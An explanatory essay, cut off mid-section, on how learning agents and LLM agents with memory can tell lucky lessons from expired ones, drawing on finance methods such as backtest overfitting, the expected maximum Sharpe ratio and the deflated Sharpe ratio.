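# When a learning agent should stop trusting lessons from a past environment

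## How agents learn from outcomes, and two ways a lesson can be wrong

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions, observes the results and uses them to choose better actions later. A lesson is anything it keeps from past results to guide those choices, such as an estimate of how often an action succeeds, a stored example or a written rule about how to do a job. Lessons save the agent from starting over on every task, but they can be wrong in two ways. Some were wrong from the start and looked good only because the first few outcomes happened to go well. Others were right when the agent learned them but became wrong when its environment changed. An agent that never drops a lesson will collect both kinds, but one that drops a lesson at the first failure will also lose good ones, since even a good rule sometimes fails.

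Researchers in quantitative finance, which uses statistical rules to pick trades, have worked on the same two errors for decades. They choose among very many trading strategies using a few years of noisy prices, in markets that change. Much, but not all, of what they worked out applies to other agents that learn from outcomes.

### The learning loop

The agent acts, sees an outcome, stores a lesson, and applies the lesson when a similar situation comes up. Each application, together with its outcome, is one use of the lesson. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in agents built on large language models (LLMs, the neural networks behind chatbots), expresses this loop as a formula. At each step, the agent draws its action from a probability distribution that depends on its fixed instructions, the current observation and whatever it has just retrieved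 from memory. Stored lessons affect the action through retrieval, so a wrong lesson does harm when the agent retrieves it.

The simplest form of lesson is a value estimate, a number for how well an action works. If the agent scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the natural estimate after n uses is the average score, which it can update one outcome at a time:

new estimate = old estimate + (latest outcome − old estimate) / n

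This formula gives every outcome the same weight, however old. By the fiftieth use, a single result can move the estimate by two percentage points at most. This limits the effect of noise, but it also makes the estimate slow to adjust when the environment changes.

A lesson can also take the form of a change to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. Further training on past attempts can make a successful habit more likely without storing a written description of it. Such a lesson is hard to read, date or delete on its own.

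The third form, a written rule in a memory file, has no such problem, and most current work on LLM agents concerns it. The approach goes back to two systems from 2023. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task and received a score, often just success or failure. After a failure, a language model read the record of the attempt and wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong. The agent kept the reflection and tried the same task again from the start. It usually stored only one to three reflections, because models at the time could read only a limited amount of text at once. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts.

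Those reflections served one task each. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023) designed *ExpeL* to learn rules that would carry over to new tasks. The agent first gathered successful and failed attempts on training tasks. A language model then compared failures with successes, looked for patterns among the successes, and edited a shared list of rules. Each rule it added started with a count of two. Upvoting or rewriting a rule raised its count by one, downvoting lowered it by one, and a rule left the list when its count reached zero. One surviving rule was to "consider the answer might be in the observations already made". With its rules and retrieved examples, the agent answered 39% of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that requires searching Wikipedia, compared with 28% for the same kind of agent without them.

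The voting scheme is an early effort to deal with wrong lessons. Zhao and colleagues said they used it because even a successful attempt can be a poor guide. But the votes count how often a language model agreed with a rule when reading old attempts, not how often the rule worked. The agent applied the finished list to its test tasks, and the results didn't change the counts.

Agents now in everyday use keep lessons in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes notes for itself, including corrections from the user and approaches the user has confirmed. The agent loads the start of an index file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, in every new conversation. Notes stay until the user or the agent edits or deletes them. The software can stamp a note with the time of writing. It also reminds the agent to merge or drop stale entries when the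 index nears its size limit, so a short index of outdated notes won't trigger the reminder.

Other systems let the agent rewrite more of itself. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) compares methods that don't change the model's weights, from retrieving memory items to editing the agent's instructions, skill files and controlling code. When deciding what to trust, we can treat all of these as longer written lessons.

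### Lucky lessons and expired lessons

A lucky lesson was never true but scored well by chance, while an expired lesson was true once and no longer is. Suppose a sales agent notices that customers reply more often to messages it sends on Tuesday mornings. If the weekday makes no difference and the first dozen Tuesdays happened to go well, the lesson is lucky. If Tuesdays did work until the customers' company moved its weekly meeting to that time, the lesson has expired.

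By the time the agent becomes suspicious, a lucky lesson and an expired one can look identical, with a good early record followed by mediocre results. They still need different treatment. The early record of a lucky lesson was misleading from the start, and more data from any period will help show that the lesson is wrong. The early record of an expired lesson was accurate for conditions that no longer exist, so adding more data from those conditions makes the estimate worse. The agent also has less reason to erase an expired lesson permanently, because the old conditions may return.

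An agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next, according to Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026). Its remedy is a process called "dreaming", which reorganizes stored memory and corrects mistakes in it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) studies the moment of writing and finds that better results on the task at hand are an unreliable reason to store a lesson permanently. It also reports that many updates that seem useful contain unsafe shortcuts or are worded as if they apply more widely than they do.

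That last fault doesn't fit either definition neatly, because a rule may work every time on the tasks that produced it and fail on others even when luck played no part and the world hasn't changed. But if those other tasks later make up a larger share of the agent's work, the rule's success rate will fall just as an expired lesson's does, and the agent will face the same decision.

### Ways an environment can change

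An environment is stationary if the probabilities linking actions to outcomes stay the same over time. An action has the same chance of succeeding in a given situation in June as it had in March, so an outcome from last year counts as much as one from this morning. In a nonstationary environment those probabilities change, so older outcomes may count for less.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt using the history in their input while their weights stay fixed. It describes this history as having a lifetime, and sorts changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how much of it the agent can observe.

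An abrupt change happens on a specific date, as when a software update renames a command and every rule that mentions the old name starts failing. Economists call a lasting change like this a structural break. A gradual change, such as a drift in customers' tastes, has no specific date to find. A rule that worked 65% of the time in spring works 60% of the time in summer and 50% by winter. In a recurring change, the environment switches among a few conditions and returns to earlier ones, as a shop does between the holiday season and the rest of the year. An agent that deletes its holiday rules after each season has to relearn them the next year.

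How much the agent can see matters at least as much as speed. A renamed command produces an error message on first use. Other changes are visible only in the reward, the score the agent receives. For example, suppose a client who used to like long reports now wants short ones. The agent's tools work as before and its actions produce the same documents, but the ratings are lower. Those ratings are its only evidence, so if they already varied a good deal, the agent will need many of them to be confident that anything changed.

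Written memory makes such changes harder to notice. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge often fails without any obvious sign and can remain close in meaning to the current task. An agent that searches its memory by similarity will therefore keep retrieving it. *EvoArena* (2026) tests agents in settings that change from version to version, where strong systems get substantially worse. Part of what they knew remains valid, though, so wiping the memory after every change would discard knowledge that still applies.

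### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

A backtest is a standard way in finance to evaluate a strategy before risking money on it. It simulates how the strategy would have performed on past data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, distinguish in-sample performance, measured on the data used to design or choose the strategy, from out-of-sample performance, measured on data that wasn't used for either. A backtest is realistic when the two agree.

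The same division applies to LLM agents. ExpeL's training tasks are in-sample, and its test tasks are out-of-sample. Reflexion's 130 completed tasks are closer to an in-sample score, since each reflection came from an earlier failure on the same task it then helped to solve. The result shows that reflections help an agent recover from its own mistakes, but not whether they would be useful on other tasks.

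The usual score in a backtest is the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what a safe government note pays), divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. Dividing by the standard deviation matters because a strategy that earns 5% a year with small swings gives much better evidence of skill than one that earns 5% with wild ones. With μ for the average excess return per period, σ for its standard deviation and q for the number of periods in a year, the annual ratio is

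SR = (μ / σ) × √q

Nobody knows μ and σ exactly, so an analyst estimates them from a finite record, and the estimate has a standard error, the typical distance between it and the true value. For y years of data, Bailey and colleagues give this approximation:

standard error ≈ √[ (1 + SR² / 2q) / y ]

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, so the term with SR drops out and one year of data gives a standard error of 1. With a true ratio of 1 and 252 daily returns, the standard error is still only 1.001. A strategy with no skill will therefore, by luck, show an annual Sharpe ratio above 1 in about 16% of years.

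The US stock market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 between 1976 and 2017, and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, an exceptional performer, had 0.79. At a true ratio of 0.49, it takes about 17 years of data for the expected estimate to be two standard errors above zero. Recording returns hourly instead of daily doesn't reduce the number of years needed, because it only divides the same period into shorter intervals.

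The approximation holds for long records and assumes that returns are independent draws from a single normal distribution that doesn't change over time (stationarity). A market may well change over seventeen years, so the longer a trader waits for enough data to rule out luck, the greater the risk that the early part of the record no longer describes the current market.

### A running example

In an invented example, an agent tries 100 candidate rules and uses each one 50 times. Every use ends in success or failure. A useless rule succeeds 50% of the time, the same as chance, and a rule that works succeeds 65% of the time. The agent doesn't know how many of the 100 rules work. Each rule it scores counts as one trial, whether or not the agent keeps it, so the agent has run 100 trials, with 5,000 uses in total.

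A useless rule will succeed 25 times out of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A working rule averages 32.5 successes, with a standard deviation of 3.4. The averages are a little over two standard deviations apart. A useless rule reaches 33 successes or more only 1.6% of the time, and a working rule falls to 25 or fewer about 2% of the time. These errors are rare for a single rule, but the agent has a hundred rules to judge, and the best score among many useless rules will usually be far higher than a typical one.

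In a trader's terms, suppose each use is a bet that wins or loses one dollar, and 50 uses make up a year. A working rule then earns 30 cents per bet on average, with a standard deviation of 95 cents, which gives it an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.2, compared with 0 for a useless rule. Estimated from one year of results, either ratio has a standard error of roughly 1. The agent is therefore like a trader with one year of roughly weekly results, but the example is generous to the agent because a working rule's Sharpe ratio is nearly three times Berkshire Hathaway's.

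A lesson can also expire in this setting. Suppose a working rule's success rate drops to 50% after a structural break. Over the next 20 uses, the agent should expect 10 successes instead of 13, and chance alone typically moves that count by about 2 in either direction.

### Where the comparison with finance holds

The comparison is good when outcomes are noisy, there are many candidates, and each has a short record. Bailey and colleagues describe managers who search thousands or even millions of strategy variants. An agent that writes a new rule after every task also accumulates many candidates, and it will have used most of them only a few times before it relies on them.

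The comparison with traders is weaker when an agent can replay a task. A trader has one history of prices and can't rerun a market crash to see whether a strategy survived it by luck. The Reflexion agent could reset its environment and try again. An agent that can do this can attempt the same task many times with and without a rule, and collect in an afternoon evidence that a trader would wait years for.

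Some tasks also involve almost no luck. Zhao and colleagues write of ExpeL, "We only deal with deterministic environments", meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. On HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues let agents without reflections retry the questions they had failed, with some randomness in the model's choices, and these agents never turned a failure into a success. When retrying alone doesn't help, a success that follows a new lesson is unlikely to be luck.

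The choice of tasks still introduces chance. ExpeL's score of 39% on HotpotQA has a standard error of 1.7 points across four different splits of the questions, even though the model generated its text with randomness turned off. When an agent has tried a rule on only five tasks, the results may be due to which five tasks it happened to get.

Agents are worse off than traders when testing a new rule. A trader can test a new strategy on twenty years of past prices the same day, but an agent usually sees only the outcomes of actions it actually took. Unless the agent can replay old tasks, a new rule starts with no record, and each of the 50 uses in the running example is a real task that may go badly.

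Deterministic tasks remove most lucky lessons, but lessons can still expire. For example, a coding agent may have correctly noted that a project's tests need a local database. The note becomes false when a programmer removes the database from the tests. If following the note then causes an error, one failure is enough to show that the note is wrong. But if the agent only starts a database that nothing uses, the tests still pass and the note stays in the file.

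## Why the best-looking lesson is often lucky

Suppose all 100 rules in the running example are useless. The agent uses each rule 50 times and keeps the one with the highest success rate. That rule will have succeeded about 68% of the time, better than the 65% a typical working rule would show. Over the next 50 uses, its success rate will average 50%, and the agent may wrongly conclude that the environment has changed.

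The gap between 68% and 50% is selection luck, the part of the winning score that comes from picking the best of many candidates. Every score is a true success rate plus noise, so an agent that picks the highest score also tends to pick one that noise has raised. The amount of inflation depends on the number of candidates and the length of their records.

### The expected best score among worthless candidates

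We measure the scores of N candidates with no skill, each in standard errors above its true value. If the candidates are independent and their records are long enough, the scores are N independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). We want the average value of the largest draw.

A reasonable first guess is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, since on average one of the N draws will land above it. Let Z⁻¹[p] stand for the level that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p. The guess is then

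α = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N]

For 100 candidates α is 2.33. This is a little too low, because the best of 100 draws is sometimes far above α and seldom far below it. As N grows, the distribution of the largest draw approaches a known skewed shape, the Gumbel distribution, centered near α and with a spread of

β = Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)] − α

Here e is about 2.718, so β is the distance above α at which a single draw's chance of going higher has shrunk by another factor of e. The mean of a Gumbel distribution lies γ spreads above its central value, where γ ≈ 0.5772 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Adding γβ to α gives the formula that Bailey and colleagues prove in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

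E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

The approximation gives 1.57 for 10 candidates and 2.53 for 100. The exact values are 1.54 and 2.51, so it is already good for small searches.

A simpler expression, √(2 ln N), is an upper bound on E[max]. For any positive number t, exp(t × E[max]) is at most the average of exp(t × max). That average is at most the sum of the averages of exp(t × draw) over all N draws, which is N × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E[max] ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N). For 100 candidates the bound is 3.03. The proof doesn't require the candidates to be independent, so the bound also holds for a search through near-copies of one idea.

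After one year, the standard error of a worthless strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is 1, so E[max] is also the expected best Sharpe ratio on one year of data. A researcher who tries ten worthless configurations on one year of prices will find a best ratio of 1.57 on average, about twice Berkshire Hathaway's long-run figure. Ten is a very small search, since a strategy with only seven on/off settings has 128 configurations. If all are worthless and behave independently, the best ratio will average more than 2.6.

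### How long the record has to be

More data shrinks the noise. With y years of data the standard error is 1/√y, and the expected best Sharpe ratio among worthless strategies falls to E[max]/√y. If S is the highest value we are willing to let that expected best reach, solving for y gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length, in years:

minimum length ≈ (E[max] / S)² < 2 ln N / S²

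With S set to 1, two years of data support about 7 independent configurations, and five years support about 45. With exactly 45 configurations on five years of data, the best one exceeds a ratio of 1 in only about 44% of searches, because the formula controls an average that a few very high winners pull up. Bailey and colleagues' claim that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a ratio of 1 is therefore too strong. They describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient, since a researcher can overfit a longer record too.

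The last column of this table applies the formula to rules that succeed half the time by chance.

| Worthless candidates tried | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio, one year of data | Years needed to bring it down to 1 | Expected best success rate, 50 uses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 61% |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 | 66% |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 | 73% |

Most of the inflation comes early. The first ten candidates add 11 percentage points to the expected best success rate, while the 900 between 100 and 1,000 add only 5, so an agent can't avoid the inflation just by keeping its search small.

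### The best of 100 rules

The best of 100 useless rules should score about 2.53 standard deviations above their average of 25 successes out of 50, which gives 25 + 2.53 × 3.54 = 33.9 successes, or 68%. An exact binomial calculation gives 33.8. A single useless rule seldom reaches 33 successes, but there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 100 will.

Longer records help here too. To bring the expected observed success rate of the best-looking useless rule down to 60%, the agent would have to use each rule (2.53 × 0.5 / 0.1)² ≈ 160 times, or 16,000 uses in total instead of 5,000.

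The calculation so far assumes that no rule works. If ten of the 100 do, the winner will usually be one of them, because the best of ten working rules averages 37 or 38 successes. The agent will still overrate it, estimating its success rate at about 75% when the true rate is 65%. If only one rule works, it will finish alone in first place in about a third of searches. How much the agent should trust a given winning score therefore depends heavily on how many of the rules work, which the agent doesn't know.

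An agent's rules are seldom independent, since many will be rewordings of each other. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) simulates 500 worthless strategies and scores each by how many standard errors its average return is from zero, in either direction. When the strategies were independent, the highest score averaged 3.26. When they fell into ten groups of near-identical copies, it averaged 1.90, the same as for ten independent strategies. An agent with 100 rules that express ten ideas has in effect run ten trials.

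Nikolopoulos also tested the winning strategies on new data. As the number of independent strategies rose from 1 to 1,000, the winner's score on the data used to select it rose from 0.81 to 3.48, but its score on new data stayed near 0.8, which is what pure noise gives on this scale. With 50 candidates, the winner passed the usual 5% significance test in 92% of the simulated searches.

Even when candidates overlap, the best one can score well by luck. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test designed for a single strategy gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. By the formula, about 100 independent strategies would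 be enough to produce a best score that high. In *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014) later ran a similar search 400 times on random prices. The winners' Sharpe ratios centered on 0.9 in-sample and zero out-of-sample.

### When a lucky winner does worse than chance

In those simulations, a lucky strategy went on to perform like any other worthless one, but Bailey and colleagues show that it can also do worse. They first simulated strategies as random walks with no trend, chose the one with the best first half and followed it through the second. The winners' Sharpe ratios ranged from 1.2 to 2.6 in the first half and scattered around zero in the second. They then shifted each path so that its average return over the whole period was zero. Any strategy that gained in the first half now had to lose the same amount in the second, so the strategies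 with the largest early gains had the largest later losses.

That constraint is artificial, but a weaker and more realistic one has the same effect. Suppose a strategy's cumulative performance m tends to return to a long-run level μ:

m now = (1 − φ) μ + φ × (m one step earlier) + noise

where φ lies between 0 and 1. On average each step removes a fraction 1 − φ of the distance to μ. With φ = 0.995, half the distance is gone after about 138 steps. A trader who picks the strategy with the highest m is likely to pick one that chance has carried well above μ. Its expected change over the next T steps is (1 − φᵀ)(μ − m), which is negative whenever m is above μ.

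Bailey and colleagues attribute these losses to "memory" in the series, but their result requires a specific kind of memory, in which gains tend to reverse. If good months tended to follow good months, a lucky winner would beat chance for a while.

An agent could meet the reversing kind when one success uses up the opportunity for the next. For example, a sales agent might write to several equally promising groups of customers. One group happens to place many orders in March, so the agent concentrates on it in April. Those customers now have full stockrooms and order less than the other groups. In the running example, the uses are independent, so the best useless rule falls back only to 50%.

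### What happened to real strategies

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote trading algorithms and backtested them on historical prices. In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio accounted for less than 2.5% of the variation in later results (R² < 0.025).

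The short follow-up partly explains that figure. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the backtests measured every one perfectly, R² on a six-month follow-up would still be only about 0.11. A low R² over such a period therefore isn't enough to show that the backtests were worthless.

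The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the backtested results. This is better evidence of selection luck than the first result, because selection luck would produce this pattern and a general change in the market wouldn't, unless the heavily tested strategies were also more fragile in some other way. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak in the backtests also helped to predict later results, and a machine-learning model combining many backtest features reached an R² of 0.17 on algorithms held out from its training.

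In a forum discussion of the paper by Wiecki and colleagues, the winner of Quantopian's first contest said he had built his entry by searching the web for stocks that had done well over the backtest period. The strategy did very well for the one month the contest measured, then failed as the market declined.

Professionals' backtests have held up badly as well. Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez studied 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, and the live records after launch averaged 4.6 years. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live trading was 73%, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), a summary of their paper. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests. The median ratio fell from 1.20 in the backtests to 0.31 in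 live trading, according to the investment researcher LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*.

Selection luck could produce a fall that large. A backtest of 10.7 years has a standard error of about 0.31, so the drop from 1.20 to 0.31 is 2.9 standard errors. If every variant a bank tried had a true ratio of 0.31, the best of roughly 300 independent variants would be expected to have a backtested ratio of 1.20, and a computer can run that many backtests quickly. But nobody outside the banks knows how many they ran, so this calculation can't establish that luck caused the fall.

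The live Sharpe ratio was negative for 65 of the 215 strategies, or 30%. Chance alone could produce a share close to this, without the reversal that Bailey and colleagues describe. A Sharpe ratio measured over 4.6 live years has a standard error of about 0.47, so if every strategy had a true ratio of 0.31, about a quarter would come out negative.

Markets may also have changed after the strategies went live, perhaps partly because other traders copied them, as may happen with published strategies. Suhonen and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the three years on either side of each launch, which left less time for slow change. Most of the fall remained, with a median of 62%. The shorter window can't have excluded the crash of 2008–09 for every strategy, because 96 of them launched between 2005 and 2009, although Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments*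 (2017) presents it as a way of avoiding the crash.

The most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. Selection luck could explain this, because a strategy with more settings has more versions to try. But a complex strategy also relies on more conditions staying the same, so changes in those conditions could explain it too.

The sample has its own selection problem. It came from a database of about 3,000 strategies, and the 73% figure covers products that banks were still running. The fall was 90% for products that banks had retired, according to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net.

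In a larger study, *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) followed 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, using data from an asset manager that employs him. With every strategy scaled to the same volatility, the average return fell from 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch to 1.0% in the twelve months after. When he compared each strategy with the average of others of its type, much of the apparent skill in the backtests disappeared, because the whole type had been doing well before launch. Returns fell most for strategies launched after an unusually good year for their type, by over four percentage points more than for those launched after a poor year.

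In Liu's result, luck and change are hard to separate. That type of strategy did earn good returns before launch, but during a favorable period that didn't last. An agent can make the same mistake if it learns its rules during an easy month, when nearly everything it tries succeeds. Comparing a rule with the others it used that month would reveal the problem, which a comparison with a fixed 50% would not show.

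### When language models run the search

Language models make it easy to generate many candidates, but studies of trading agents built on them have mostly ignored the risk that the best candidate was just lucky. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 such studies and found none that corrected its results for the number of configurations tried. In one system, FinMem, the risk setting was selected because it had the highest return during the test period itself. Several studies repeated their runs, but repetition only measures how much one configuration's results vary and doesn't correct for how the researchers chose that configuration. Of ten studies with real prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. The reviewers selected the 18 papers by hand, so these counts may not be typical of the field.

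A language model might still search better than chance. In *MadEvolve*, Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) had several models repeatedly rewrite code for trading Bitcoin, keeping the versions that scored well. They treat each version as a trial, but argue that a model's changes aren't random because it draws on knowledge of finance. If the gains were only luck, in-sample scores would climb while scores on later data stayed flat. For the code that decides how much to trade and how to place orders, performance fell much less on new data than luck alone would predict. For the code that forecasts prices, where the feedback is noisiest, some of the gain survived and some was overfitting.

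*VST* (2026), which describes a search for trading strategies by AI agents, applies the expected-maximum formula to its own results. The search produced 852 candidate portfolios. The formula estimates how high the best of them would score if none had any skill, and 47 scored higher than that. If the candidates were independent and had no skill, only about one would. Similar portfolios can get lucky together, so the 47 are weaker evidence than they seem, but they still suggest that the search found more than noise.

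That check was possible because the number of candidates was known. An agent that keeps only its surviving rules can't do this check. ExpeL's finished list, for example, doesn't show how many rules the agent tried and dropped.

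## Raising the standard of proof as more candidates are tried

An agent that has tried 100 rules should require a higher score from the best of them than an agent that has tried only one. In the running example, a useless rule has a 0.8% chance of succeeding in 34 or more of its 50 uses. If the agent had tried only one rule, a score of 34 would be good evidence that the rule works. But among 100 useless rules, there is a 54% chance that at least one will reach 34. The agent therefore needs an acceptance bar (the score a candidate must beat before the agent treats it as validated) that rises with the number of candidates tried.

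In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed a standard of proof for trading strategies that rises with the number tried. Their method also corrects for returns that aren't normally distributed. It extends a test for a single strategy, which we describe first.

### Testing a single strategy

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, measures how confident an analyst can be that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above some benchmark SR*:

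PSR(SR*) = Z[ (SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) ]

Here Z[x] is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. SR is the observed ratio per period (per day or month, not per year), and T is the number of returns. Skew is negative when large losses are more common than large gains. Kurt is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The formula divides the gap between the observed ratio and the benchmark by the standard error of the observed ratio, then converts the result to a probability.

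*The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) applies it to a fund with two years of monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59. If the returns were normally distributed, the confidence that the true ratio is above zero would be 98.2%. But the returns have a skew of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10.2, which suggests steady gains with a few severe losses. Accounting for this lowers the confidence to 91.3%. A fund like this can look excellent for two years just because few of the bad months fell in that period.

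We can also fix the confidence level and solve for T. The answer is the minimum track record length:

minimum T = 1 + (1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) × (Z⁻¹[confidence] / (SR − SR*))²

At 95% confidence and a benchmark of zero, this fund needs about 35 months of returns. If its returns were normally distributed, it would need only 15. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) point out in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* that this length, unlike the minimum backtest length in the previous section, ignores the number of trials. A candidate that wins by luck has a high observed ratio, so the formula will also give it a short required record.

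### Adding the number of trials

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probabilistic Sharpe ratio with a higher benchmark. Instead of zero, the benchmark is the best score we would expect from N worthless trials:

SR₀ = √V × { (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)] }

DSR = PSR(SR₀)

The part in braces is the expected-maximum formula from the previous section, in standard deviations. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all N trials, and multiplying by √V converts it to a Sharpe ratio. With only one trial there is no selection, so the benchmark is zero.

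The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives an example in which a researcher tries 100 strategies whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The best strategy has an annual ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, with a skew of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. For 100 trials the part in braces is 2.53, so the annual bar is √0.5 × 2.53 = 1.79. Dividing both by √252 gives a daily ratio of 0.157 and a daily bar of 0.113. The gap is 0.045 and the standard error is 0.035, so the strategy is 1.28 standard errors above the bar, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 90%.

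If the benchmark were zero, the same record would give a confidence above 99.99%. With the benchmark adjusted for the number of strategies tried, confidence would reach 95% if the researcher had tried about 45 instead of 100.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is the chance that a strategy whose true ratio was exactly at the bar would have scored lower than this one did. The post concludes from it that there is a 10% chance the strategy earns nothing. People often describe the ratio this way, but it isn't quite right, because the probability that a strategy works also depends on how many of the 100 strategies work. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing such a figure with the probability that a strategy works as one of five common errors.

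### The same bar for success rates

When each outcome is either a success or a failure, the success rate alone determines the noise, so we don't need separate terms for skew and kurtosis. The standard error of a useless rule's measured success rate is √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p₀ is the success rate by chance and n is the number of uses. With 50 uses and a chance rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points.

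If all 100 rules are useless, the spread of their scores is also about 7.1 points, so the bar is the expected best score from the previous section, 67.9%. A rule with 34 successes scores 68%, almost exactly at the bar, so the confidence is about 50%. An ordinary test of the same rule would give a confidence of over 99%.

A rule needs 40 successes out of 50 to reach 95% on the deflated scale. The chance that at least one of 100 useless rules does this is about 0.1%, far below the 5% that the threshold seems to imply. The method is this strict because it adds the full uncertainty of a single score to the expected best score, although the best of 100 scores varies much less than a single score does. Requiring 37 successes is enough to keep the chance of accepting any useless rule below 5%.

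### What the agent has to record

N and V depend on every trial, including the ones the agent abandoned. Suppose an agent tries 100 useless rules but logs only the best ten. It will count ten trials instead of 100, and it will underestimate the spread of scores because the ten best are close together. It will then set its bar near 55% instead of 68%, and all ten rules will usually clear it.

For each trial, the log should record the number of uses as well as successes. A useless rule has a 3% chance of succeeding in all of its first five uses, so a success rate of 100% may mean very little. If the agent rewrites a rule and scores it again, that counts as another trial.

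*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) builds this log into a system in which language models search for trading strategies. The models can't write their own testing code. They have to assemble each strategy from approved parts, and a single program tests it and logs the result. Gencay ran searches of up to 100 candidates with two leading models, and no strategy they found passed all the tests. Simple benchmarks that held a broad set of assets did pass, so the tests weren't impossible to pass.

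Gencay also planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed easily, because deflation only corrects for luck and the strategy's results came from knowing those prices in advance.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested whether language models could trade profitably on company news. They logged every variant they evaluated in a file that allowed additions but no deletions, and the more variants they logged, the stronger the evidence they required. No strategy they had registered in advance met that standard after trading costs. The standard was probably stricter than necessary. The team fixed those strategies before seeing the test outcomes, so trials on earlier data couldn't have inflated the test scores.

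An agent should also store how many standard errors separate each rule from the bar, not just the final probability. Santoni and colleagues analyzed 359,062 backtests from a commercial platform and found that 60–95% of the deflated Sharpe ratios, depending on the type of strategy, were recorded as exactly zero because the computer had rounded them down. A strategy 15 standard errors below the bar therefore looked the same as one 40 below it.

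### Counting trials that resemble each other

When candidates are similar, their scores rise and fall together, and the best of them has less room to stand out. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would produce the same amount of selection luck. Nikolopoulos estimates it from the correlations between scores:

effective number = N² / (sum of the squared correlations over all pairs)

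The sum counts each trial's pairing with itself once and every other pair twice. For 100 independent trials, the sum is 100 and the effective number is 100. For 100 identical trials, the sum is 10,000 and the effective number is 1. For ten groups of ten near-identical copies, the effective number is about 10.

This estimate can be far too low when all the trials share one influence. Suppose every pair among 100 useless rules has a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives an effective number of 3.9, and the best of four independent scores is expected to be about 1.0 standard errors above the true value. But the best of these 100 scores is expected to be 1.8 standard errors above it, the same as for 16 independent trials. Nikolopoulos limits the formula to searches with particular kinds of correlation and doesn't claim that it always predicts the best score.

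Other methods sort similar strategies into clusters and count the clusters. Santoni and colleagues instead compare the strategies' settings, such as the length of a moving average. This is convenient because the platform already stores the settings, but two strategies with different settings can still make nearly the same trades.

A trader tests every strategy on the same prices, so luck affects near-copies in the same way. An agent may use two wordings of one rule on different tasks, so luck can affect each wording's results separately. A hundred rules that express ten ideas therefore count as ten trials only if the agent scored the different wordings of each idea on the same outcomes, because otherwise each rule is another chance to get lucky.

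The agent can fix this by combining the records of rules that are the same. If every rule is useless, the best observed success rate among 100 separate rules is expected to be 68%. Combining them into ten rules with 500 uses each lowers that to 53.5%, which a working rule would easily exceed.

### Haircuts and estimates of the true score

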